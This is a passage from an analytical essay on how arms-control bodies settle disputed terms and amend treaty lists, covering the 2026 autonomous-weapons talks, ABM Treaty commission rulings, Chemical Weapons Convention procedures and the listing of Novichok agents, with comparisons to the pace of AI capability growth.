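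The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the description workable and the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC did criticize the draft's rules, which included no ban on autonomous weapons that target people and had lost an earlier provision limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects, such as a bus carrying soldiers, may return to civilian use before the weapon finds them.

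### Weapons already in service

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service in 1980, the year states adopted the Convention. It detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft without operator input during the engagement. Since aircraft usually have crews, the Phalanx seems to fit the September description, read literally, unless states later exempt it. The December draft explicitly left room for excluding certain types of system.

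Weapons of this kind mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. A more worrying case came in March 2020, some months after the group agreed on its guiding principles. A UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters, and said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone carried out the whole targeting process on board.

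Neither weapon made the 2012 American definition obsolete. Sari attributes the later changes to arguments about which systems the definition should cover, and none of them to a new weapon. The definition is based on how people and machines divide the work, so it does not go out of date just because the machine gets better at its part.

### The decision of November 2026

The group officially adopted its report on Friday, 4 September 2026, but the AFP story *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. On Friday evening the chair had suggested that delegations "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a late night as part of the same day.

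The parties were then to decide what to do with it at their Review Conference in November. On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling on the Convention's parties to start negotiations. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year.

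An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections and ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that they have two years to do so.

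The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both views have some merit, since the group can now draft an instrument instead of listing its elements, but a single party can still block it.

The agreed description came twelve years and four months after the first meeting, but only two years after the first provisional wording. If the new schedule holds, an instrument will exist in late 2028 at the earliest, more than 14 years after the first meeting, and a binding protocol would then still need ratification. During the two years of drafting alone, METR's time horizon would grow 100-fold at the pace of tenfold a year, or about 11-fold at the slower long-run pace.

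### Why it has taken so long

One explanation is that autonomy is hard to define. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2021 that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks (*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The Harpy illustrates the difficulty, because it is hard to say who selected its target. The ICRC also changed its mind about the word "identify", even though it has no weapons of its own to protect.

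But this can't account for most of the twelve years. In September 2025 the group was discussing a system that "once activated, can identify, select and engage a target", which adds one verb to the American wording of 2012. The unfinished definition also didn't deter the states that wanted to go ahead. That same month, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66.

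The other explanation is that major powers do not want binding rules and use the definition to delay them. Bruun and colleagues lean this way, arguing that the seemingly technical disputes reflect states' vested interests in which weapons a future instrument would leave out. In 2018, for example, the United Kingdom told the group that the Phalanx, which its own navy uses, could detect targets but could not use its own reasoning to both detect and select them.

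Russia fits this explanation best. It insisted on "lethal", voted against the resolution in October and held out on the last night in Geneva. The United States fits it only partly. It also insisted on "lethal" and opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it has had its own definition since 2012 and joined the consensus on the group's definition. According to Løvold, both countries prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. They object to being bound, and they can keep objecting however well anyone defines the weapon.

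India's motive is less clear. It argued for the narrower description and largely got it, since the final text joins all three functions with "and". Its worry about guided missiles was reasonable, and Japan and Singapore shared it, though a narrower description would also suit a country that wants to keep its options open. China insisted on "lethal" too, yet neither China nor India was among the five that voted against negotiations in October. This evidence is too weak to conclude that either used the definition to prevent a treaty.

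States that want a ban also have an interest in the wording, because a broader description would restrict more weapons. New Zealand and Panama argued for a broader description but eventually accepted the narrower text and kept pressing for a treaty, so they evidently did not think the definition was worth the delay.

States agreed on the definition in September, but eleven weeks later the conference failed over legal force. If the definition had been the main obstacle, that agreement should have cleared the way to negotiations. Some states had also caused delays without disputing definitions. The *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes how they refused to confirm the rules of procedure and blocked observers from taking part.

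Resistance to binding rules therefore explains more of the delay than technical difficulty does, although the difficulty probably accounts for much of the redrafting since 2024. But the September agreement may have been possible only because it committed nobody to anything. Turkey joined it but stated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and the description leaves room for later changes. Sari expects the unresolved questions to come back in any negotiations. A government that accepted "operating together" in a working description may examine the phrase much more carefully if a treaty uses it to define which weapons are illegal.

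## Settling disputed terms by consensus in a treaty's commission

A treaty's commission that only has to settle what one existing word means should have an easier job than the expert group in Geneva, which had to describe autonomous weapons from scratch. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to carry out the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It is a good case to examine because the United States has declassified some of the commission's papers.

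The treaty, signed that May, limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Many officials believed that neither side would accept limits on its missiles if the other could build a shield against them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a report for the US Congress last updated in April 2000. The treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

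### From a question to a signed text

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing published six weeks later with deletions, describes how the commission worked. Each government sent a delegation led by a commissioner, and the delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year.

On the American side, a compliance question usually began with something the intelligence agencies had noticed. An interagency group examined the evidence and set out the options, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. The commissioner then gave his Soviet counterpart advance notice if he could, although either could raise any relevant subject at a meeting. They could also write to each other between sessions, and either could call a special session.

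The delegations worked on drafts in full meetings, informal meetings and working groups, and this work was private unless both commissioners agreed to publish it. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that someone had violated the agreement.

Neither commissioner could commit his government. One Saturday evening in December 1972, Graybeal accepted a compromise on the commission's rules, subject to his government's approval. The following Monday, he had to tell the Soviet delegation that the compromise was hard to reconcile with his instructions, according to the US SALT Delegation's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972). The two sides did not sign the rules until May 1973.

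Once both governments approved, the commissioners initialed or signed the text in English and Russian. Their first major task was to agree on what counted as dismantling a missile launcher, which took 13 months from the commission's first session. In April 1974, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 252* (1974) gave Graybeal the President's permission to accept a joint draft. He and the Soviet commissioner initialed the procedures in June, as minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission record, and the two foreign ministers signed them on 3 July, the day they took effect. Under the procedures, a launcher counted as dismantled only if restoring it would take at least as long as building a new one.

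### "Tested in an ABM mode"

A country could try to evade the ABM Treaty by upgrading its anti-aircraft missiles to stop long-range missiles and claiming that they were still meant for aircraft. Article VI therefore prohibited giving non-ABM missiles and radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, and testing them "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not define that phrase. The United States had stated its interpretation seven weeks before the treaty was signed, but that statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

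In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw what looked like a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system tracking long-range missiles in flight. When the United States raised this in the commission, the Soviet side replied that it had tested no air defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement. The tracking stopped soon afterwards, years before the two sides agreed on the definition.

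A second dispute began in October 1975, when the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The treaty allowed such radars at "current or additionally agreed test ranges", but the two sides had never confirmed a list of the current ones.

The commission discussed these provisions in 1977 and 1978, and on 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialed an Agreed Statement on both subjects. In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the new US commissioner, Robert Buchheim (1978), set out how the parties understood it. Radars built and used only as instruments for weapons tests would not count as tested in an ABM mode, but the parties limited where some of them could be placed. For phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, the limits depended on the radar's "potential", its average power multiplied by the area of its antenna. A radar with a potential above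 three million, a figure the two sides had already used in 1972, could be placed only at the agreed test ranges. A weaker one could also be placed where long-range missiles land in tests, or anywhere if it took no measurements of those missiles. A missile passing through a radar's field of view was not by itself evidence of an ABM test.

The statement took effect the day it was initialed and needed no ratification. The two countries agreed on it about five years after the first sightings and less than four years after the United States complained, and the talks on the wording took at most two of those years. The low stakes probably helped, since both countries ran radars of these kinds and the statement let them keep using them.

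But because of this privacy, a history of the commission that the US government gave the senators in 1979 mentions only "useful discussions" of certain provisions. Its readers could not have known that the phrase now had an agreed meaning.

Graybeal, who had left the commission in 1976, warned the senators that exact limits on testing "in an ABM mode" could lead the other side to design around them. The 1978 understandings partly guard against this by sending ambiguous cases back to the commission. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (June 1985) added a rule for test ranges. Neither side would operate air defence equipment at a range while a long-range missile was on its way there or during the launch of an ABM interceptor. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forced one side to do so, that side would notify the other within 30 days.

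This rule also took effect at once, even though relations were poor. The Reagan administration had heavily downplayed the commission since 1981, as Everard describes in *Arms Control Discourse*. Later in 1985, it announced a much more permissive "broad" reading of the whole treaty.

The same two delegations could not agree on the meaning of "heavy". A companion agreement of 1972 barred each side from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators would not agree to a definition. On the last day of the talks, the United States announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet side objected and later deployed the SS-19, and the United States complained about the missile's size in early 1975. After some discussion, the commission left the matter to the negotiators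 of the next treaty, SALT II. In June 1979 they defined heavy missiles by launch weight and payload, but that treaty never entered into force. This dispute was much harder to settle than the one over what a radar may do during a test, because one side had already built the missile in question.

### The line between theatre and strategic missile defence

During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at forces in Saudi Arabia, and the American Patriot batteries were of limited use against them. The attacks increased American interest in better theatre missile defences, which counter short- and medium-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these as long as they could not counter long-range missiles, but it drew no precise line between the two kinds of defence. In late 1993 the Clinton administration began negotiating one with Russia.

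The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States wanted the treaty not to restrict its advanced systems, even if they had some theoretical capability against long-range missiles. Russia wanted to limit what those systems could do because it feared the United States might use them against Russian nuclear missiles.

The negotiators settled on quantities that each side could observe in a test: how fast the interceptor flies, and how fast and far the target missile flies. For targets they chose at most 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres. These are nearly the same limit stated twice, because a ballistic missile's speed largely determines its range. If one ignores air resistance and assumes the most efficient trajectory, the speed $v$ needed to travel a distance $d$ is

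$$v = \sqrt{\frac{GM}{R}\cdot\frac{2\sin(d/2R)}{1+\sin(d/2R)}}$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, $M$ its mass and $G$ the gravitational constant. A range of 3,500 kilometres requires about 5.2 kilometres per second, while 10,000 kilometres, a typical intercontinental distance, requires about 7.2. A defence tested only against the slower targets has not shown that it can stop the faster ones.

Interceptor speed was harder to settle. A faster interceptor can travel further in the few minutes available and so protect a larger area, which makes it more useful but also more like a national shield. The limit that emerged was 3 kilometres per second, but the United States was planning faster systems. In March 1997 both countries said they had no plans for interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents*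 (1997).

The result was two agreed statements. Under the first, from the Standing Consultative Commission (1997), a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if its tests stayed within the target limits. The second applied the same target limits to faster systems and banned space-based interceptors, but it did not declare the faster systems compliant. Each country would judge these hardest cases for itself, and the United States had already decided that its Navy Theater Wide system complied, as the Arms Control Association reported in *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*.

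Even this took almost four years. The sides had agreed in 1996 on confidence-building measures and on which states would take the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, but they still disagreed about faster interceptors. At a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin settled the main elements and told their experts to finish quickly. The commission completed the texts by 21 August, according to the Acronym Institute, and five states (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) signed them on 26 September. The negotiations took more than three years before the presidents stepped in and six months afterwards. Over a period as long as the full negotiations, METR's time horizon would grow several thousandfold at the fast pace, or nearly a hundredfold at the slow one. In Helsinki the presidents also noted that theatre defence technology was at an early stage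 and would need continued consultations (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

The statements never took legal effect. The 1978 statement had needed only two sets of initials, but Clinton said he would treat the new ones as amendments and send them to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty on nuclear arms cuts. It did so in April 2000, when the administration was already looking for larger changes to the ABM Treaty. The statements were also tied to the agreement on the Soviet Union's successors, and some members of Congress disliked that agreement because it preserved a treaty they considered outdated. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. An agreed interpretation is fast only while legislators accept it as one, and by the late 1990s Congress was no longer willing to leave that judgment to the President.

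### Chemicals in low concentrations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules and requires states to declare industrial plants that handle more than certain amounts of them. Many ordinary products contain a little of a listed chemical, so the Convention required its conference of states parties to write guidelines on when a mixture is too dilute to need declaring. The guidelines had to consider whether someone could easily recover the chemical and whether the total amount posed a risk.

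The signatories put this task on a list of preparatory work in 1993, before the Convention entered into force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, refers to that list in the title of its *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999). The conference followed this first decision with another in May 2000 to bring the rules for Schedules 2 and 3 closer together.

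That still left the three toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2: amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide; BZ, which causes delirium; and PFIB, a poisonous gas that is a by-product of making plastics such as Teflon. The conference settled the limits for these on 2 December 2009, in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009). By then the Convention had been in force for 12 and a half years, and almost 17 years had passed since the signatories took on the task.

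Settling the chemistry can hardly have taken that long. A concentration limit determines which companies must file declarations and may have to admit inspectors, so a government whose industry is used to a generous limit has a reason to resist a stricter one. Because the conference normally decides by consensus, that government can delay a decision for years.

The decision asked states to apply the limits "as soon as practicable", following their own constitutional processes. In July 2025, more than 15 years later, the OPCW was still checking whether they had done so, and published its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

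### From film to digital cameras

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since January 2002, allowed its 34 parties to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The first aircraft carried black-and-white film cameras, some based on 1970s technology, with a resolution of 30 centimetres, roughly the size of the smallest detail they could show. In 2006 a working group of the treaty's commission began to explore the technical and legal requirements for digital cameras, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023).

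The rules lagged behind camera technology from the start. By 2007, digital cameras already dominated aerial photography and film was disappearing, according to the working group's own account, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). *Open Skies* (2008), a cable from the US Mission to the OSCE, reported that the commission still had not agreed on digital cameras when its session ended in July 2008.

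A Russian An-30 aircraft was certified for digital equipment in 2014, so it took up to eight years from the start of the work before a digital camera could fly under the treaty. Most other countries were only starting to switch when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) appeared.

Each new combination of aircraft and camera also needs its own certification. When Russia submitted a digital system for its Tu-154 in 2016, 64 experts from 22 countries came to inspect it. A Russian official told Russian Aviation that Russia had carried out about 300 tests in the previous three years. The United States, which by then was buying its own digital system, insisted that the aircraft could not make treaty flights until all the parties agreed that its sensors met the requirements, according to UNIAN's *TASS*.

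The parties needed procedures for handling digital images and a way to confirm that they stayed within the limit, because a digital image is easier to copy and process than a roll of film. The Center says that digital cameras gave the flights no additional capabilities, and companies were already selling slightly sharper satellite pictures. The limit still applied after the change because it concerned how much detail a picture shows, whatever kind of camera took it. The flights could also continue on film in the meantime, so the delay was expensive and inconvenient but did not make the treaty meaningless.

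### The use of biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its first article does not mention using them. The Geneva Protocol already banned their use, subject to some parties' reservations about retaliation.

Iran proposed adding a ban on use to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the parties considered the proposal at their review conference in Geneva from 25 November to 6 December 1996, according to the agenda in *Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Convention* (1996). An amendment might have made it seem that states that failed to ratify it were free to use the weapons. The conference instead reaffirmed in its *Final Document* that use is "effectively prohibited under Article I". Disarmament Diplomacy's *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference edges towards overhaul*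 (1996) reports that the Convention had 138 parties at the time. Because the conference decided by consensus, any party present could have blocked that sentence.

The conference dealt with Iran's proposal in 12 days, so the 21 years between the treaty's entry into force and the statement are a poor measure of how fast the parties could act. The argument for the statement was easy to accept because no government wanted to defend a right to spread disease, and a state can hardly use a weapon that it may not make, acquire or keep.

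### Why some cases were faster

The table counts from the date when a party raised the question, or when work on it began.

| Question | States taking part | Time to a decision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested in an ABM mode" | 2 | Almost 4 years | Same day |
| "Heavy" missiles | 2 | Over 4 years, in a new treaty | Never |
| Theatre missile defence | 2, later 5 | Almost 4 years | Never |
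| Dilute chemicals, Schedule 2A | 188 by 2009 | Almost 17 years | Applied country by country |
| Digital cameras | 34 | Up to 8 years | On certification of each system |
| Use of biological weapons | 138 | 12 days | Same day |

How long agreement takes depends less on the number of parties than on whether any of them has a reason to object. Two delegations spent more than four years on the term "heavy" and passed the problem on to others, while 138 states agreed on biological weapons in less than two weeks. More parties do mean more possible vetoes, though, and the two slowest cases come from large treaties.

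Technical questions weren't reliably settled faster than political ones, either. The questions about cameras and chemical mixtures look like work for engineers and chemists, but they took the longest. The statement on biological weapons, a legal and political decision with almost no technical content, took less time.

Outside pressure seems to help if it reaches people who can change their country's position. The Gulf War drew attention to theatre missile defence, but the talks sped up only when two presidents gave instructions. In June 1991, seven months after signing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union ended a dispute over tanks and other equipment it had moved to naval and other units by accepting limits on them "outside the framework of the Treaty". According to Hansard (1991), this cleared the way to ratification. The chemical mixtures had no such deadline, and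 no president was likely to spend time on them.

When parties cannot reach consensus on a disputed term, they can vote instead. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did this on 1 December 2021, deciding by 85 votes to 10 that using aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not a permitted form of law enforcement, according to the US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report*. The vote followed what Switzerland (2022) called many years of discussions.

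How much a government stood to lose explains these cases best. The 1978 statement let both sides keep their radars, and the one on biological weapons took away nothing that any party admitted to wanting. The definition of "heavy" would have restricted a missile the Soviet Union was deploying, and the limit on interceptor speed conflicted with American plans. This explanation fits the camera case less well, because almost everyone stood to gain from the switch. The delay there seems to have come from the work itself and from a commission in which nobody was in a hurry.

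Six cases can't establish this as a rule, and it is easy to decide afterwards that little was at stake in the ones that went quickly. The sample is better for ruling out the claims that having few parties guarantees speed or that having many prevents it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove each.

The cases are not a fair sample either, because they are known only from public documents or public quarrels. The direction of the bias is unclear. Questions that a commission quietly dropped are missing, which makes commissions look more effective than they are, but quick, routine clarifications are probably missing too. Buchheim told the senators that his commission spent the overwhelming part of its time on implementation and only a small fraction on questions of compliance, and most of that work stayed private.

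Three of the six also involve the same two governments, which built the weapons themselves and could order changes to their own programmes. An AI commission would often discuss systems that belong to companies, and its members might need a company's cooperation even to find out what a system can do. The switch from film to digital cameras is the closest match, since private firms drove it and the treaty's rules had to follow. But that switch happened only once, and the commission could take eight years over it because the old cameras still worked.

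## The shortened amendment procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a shorter procedure for technical changes to its annexes, with a deadline for almost every step. The parties completed three changes under this procedure between 1997 and 2020. One of them added chemicals to the Convention's lists after an attack with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

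### What listing a chemical changes

Schedule 1, the strictest of the three, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely. Each schedule has a part A for toxic agents and a part B for their precursors, the chemicals used to make them (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

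Under OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical qualifies for Schedule 1 if it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a chemical weapon. It can also qualify if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a close resemblance in structure and likely effects to a chemical already on the list.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, as the annex states in the version that Canada reprints in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995). The Salisbury attack therefore broke the Convention even though the agent was on none of the schedules.

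Listing a chemical changes how much states have to report and what inspectors get to see. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than a tonne in total. It may send them only to another party to the convention, normally with 30 days' notice. It has to describe each facility that works with them, report past and planned activities every year, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from declarations.

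The Schedule 1 rules affect very few sites. At the end of 2004, 21 states had declared 27 Schedule 1 facilities, compared with 433 plant sites for Schedule 2 and 508 for Schedule 3, according to the OPCW (2005). Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 therefore burdens industry much less than the limits on dilute Schedule 2 chemicals, which took the parties almost 17 years to settle.

### The procedure and its deadlines

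An ordinary amendment to the Convention is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, at least a third of the parties, currently 65 states, must first support holding a special conference. The conference must then adopt the text by a majority of all parties, with no state voting against. Finally, every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment, so a delay in one state can hold it up for all parties.

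Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article set out the shorter procedure, which covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, except for a few sensitive parts, such as the rules on inspections that one party demands of another. All changes to the schedules must use this procedure, so an opponent of adding a chemical can't force the proposal into the ordinary procedure by calling it political.

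Any party can start the process by sending a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. All parties have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands. A change approved this way takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties of the approval, without any state having to ratify it.

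The maximum for an unopposed change is about 360 days, plus time for paperwork. The four limits add up to 420 days, but the first two overlap because both seem to run from the day the proposal arrives. The Council can recommend a different period in place of the 180 days, but it cannot do so for the 90 days allowed for objections.

If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the conference of all parties, which normally meets once a year, so an objection can add many months. The conference treats the proposal as a matter of substance, which it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting if it fails to reach consensus. A single objector can therefore delay a change to the schedules but needs allies to block it, whereas in the talks on autonomous weapons a single state can block a proposal.

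### Two changes that loosened the rules

The first two uses of the procedure changed the Verification Annex, which contains the rules on declarations and inspections, rather than the schedules. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official consolidated text, records both changes as additions to the annex.

The earlier change concerned saxitoxin, a toxin that causes some cases of shellfish poisoning. Saxitoxin is in Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it for medical and diagnostic work, and the requirement to give 30 days' notice of transfers hindered that work. The problem was already on the Council's agenda when the OPCW held a technical seminar on it in 1998. Since 31 October 1999, a state sending 5 milligrams or less for such purposes has only had to report the transfer when it takes place. The parties had to correct the new paragraph in March 2000.

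The other change was for Libya, which joined the Convention in 2004 and wanted to convert its chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a factory for medicines against AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The Convention allowed such conversions, but the deadline had passed the year before. In early July 2004 the United States was still promising a proposal by the middle of the month. The Council recommended the change in October, nobody objected, and it took effect on 31 January 2005, the day the period for objections ended. The process took less than seven months because the parties skipped the 180-day wait.

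The process was less smooth than the dates suggest. The US ambassador to the OPCW, Eric Javits (2004), in a cable published as *Cablegate*, reported that Russia came to support the proposal only late in the session and that India and Pakistan had concerns about its format and scope. Germany supported the recommendation but warned that it might have to object, because the 90 days included Christmas and the German parliament might not find time to consider the matter. Germany did not object in the end, but a deadline long enough for diplomats can evidently be too short for a legislature, even when its government is in favour.

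Both changes relaxed a rule, and no state had much to lose from either. They show that the procedure can work within its limits, but they give little evidence of how it works when a powerful state dislikes a change.

### Why nobody listed the Novichoks earlier

Novichok is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War under a programme called Foliant. Like sarin and VX, they block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to function. Russia has always denied researching or producing them.

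Western governments knew of the programme by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they kept the Novichok agents out of the negotiations on the Convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and because a public list would have revealed a new class of poison to other states and terrorists. The original Schedule 1 therefore did not include the Novichoks.

The second reason lost much of its force around 2008, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures for the agents in his memoir *State Secrets*. Even then, no state proposed to list them, partly for lack of verifiable evidence. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW until the end of 2019, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 and found nothing that could confirm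 the claims. The structures in different publications contradicted one another, and there were no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection.

This is a good reason for the board's caution but a weaker one for that of governments, some of which presumably knew more than had been published. But a government that proposed particular structures would have revealed which of the conflicting accounts was right, and the old worry about sources would have applied again. The gain must also have looked small, since using the agents was already illegal and nobody was known to be using them.

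### From Salisbury to a new schedule

The attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, and his daughter Yulia changed that. Both survived, but in late June 2018 two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died in July. Britain blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia denied responsibility.

The table shows how long each step took. The proposal and decision dates come from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), which reprints the conference's two decisions.

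| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of Novichoks | 226 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals | 270 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council turns down the Russian proposal | 358 |
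| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal | 401 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia drops its fifth group | 569 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals | 633 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force | 826 |

The first 226 days passed before the procedure began. Guatemala had already raised the possibility of changing the schedules on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General prepare a draft. But Kelle notes that the states calling for action did not fully appreciate that one of them had to submit a formal request. The OPCW also had to identify the poison, which its designated laboratories had done by 12 April. The Director-General then asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice on new types of nerve agent.

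After the three countries submitted their proposal, the Director-General and the Council narrowly met their deadlines. The Director-General's evaluation took 59 of the 60 days allowed, and the Council adopted its recommendation by consensus on day 90. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. If no state had objected, the new entries could have been in force by about mid-October 2019.

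The two proposals differed most in the breadth of their definitions. Each entry in the joint proposal describes a molecular skeleton and allows various side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, so it covers a very large number of related compounds, including many that nobody has ever made. Russia's first two groups came from the same two families but allowed almost no variation. Read literally, the first covers six compounds and the second only one, so a chemist could have made a compound outside both groups by lengthening a side chain.

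Russia's other three groups were new. The third was one more Novichok that Mirzayanov had described. The fourth consisted of two families of carbamates, poisons that are chemically unrelated to Novichoks but have a similar effect. The United States had studied them during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons. The fifth contained chemicals that some publications had also called Novichoks but whose structures were quite unlike those Mirzayanov had described.

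The OPCW's staff concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted all five groups as a package, the Council rejected all of them. On 9 April 2019, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both proposals went to the conference in November.

Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the three sponsors insisted that the conference decide on them separately. Costanzi and Koblentz think Russia then recognised that it would not win support for the fifth group. Russia withdrew that group in September, and the remaining four gave nobody a strong reason to object. In *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, McLeish also credits the withdrawal with opening the way to consensus. The conference adopted both proposals in a few seconds, with a single stroke of the gavel, and spontaneous applause followed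 (CBW Events, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, 2019).

The possibility of a vote probably helped too. In the same week, the conference split over the OPCW's budget, which paid for a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and China spoke against the budget, but it passed by 106 votes to 19. Russia could expect a similar result if it refused to compromise on the Novichoks. By compromising, it got American-researched chemicals onto the list alongside the Soviet ones, which may have mattered more to Russia than the fifth group.

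The listing took 407 days from proposal to decision and 600 days from proposal to entry into force. An unopposed change would have taken about 360 days, so Russia's objection added roughly 240. The listing entered into force 826 days, or 27 months, after the attack. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow 180-fold at the fast pace and 14-fold at the slow one.

Counting from the attack understates how long the change took. It came more than eleven years after the publication of Mirzayanov's structures and more than twenty after Western governments learned of the programme. The procedure's deadlines apply only after a state has made a proposal, so they did not shorten the much longer period in which no state wanted to make one.

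The delay may also have given Russia time to avoid declaring a site. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed the Novichoks. States did not have to declare a site under the new entries if they had dismantled it before June 2020, so, as Costanzi and Koblentz point out, demolishing the institute in time would spare Russia from declaring it.

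### What the new entries missed

The compromise lengthened the list but left gaps. The third Russian group was added as a single compound, although the joint proposal had shown how to list a whole family. Costanzi and Koblentz warn that someone could develop close relatives of that compound that Schedule 1 would not cover. They also point to another Novichok family in Mirzayanov's book that neither proposal included, and to many carbamates outside the two listed families, some reportedly at least as potent as VX. They recommend adding all of these, which would mean repeating the procedure.

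In August 2020, less than three months after the parties added new chemicals to the schedules in June, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed samples from him and found a nerve agent that was not in any of the schedules. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several of the newly added chemicals.

Kelle sees this as a sign that any list is limited, since it can name only what its drafters have thought of, and a chemist can often find a variant. That seems right, but the listing is still useful. The OPCW has since added verified data on some of the new chemicals to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook includes 84 of the newly listed Schedule 1 chemicals.

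### When states applied the changes

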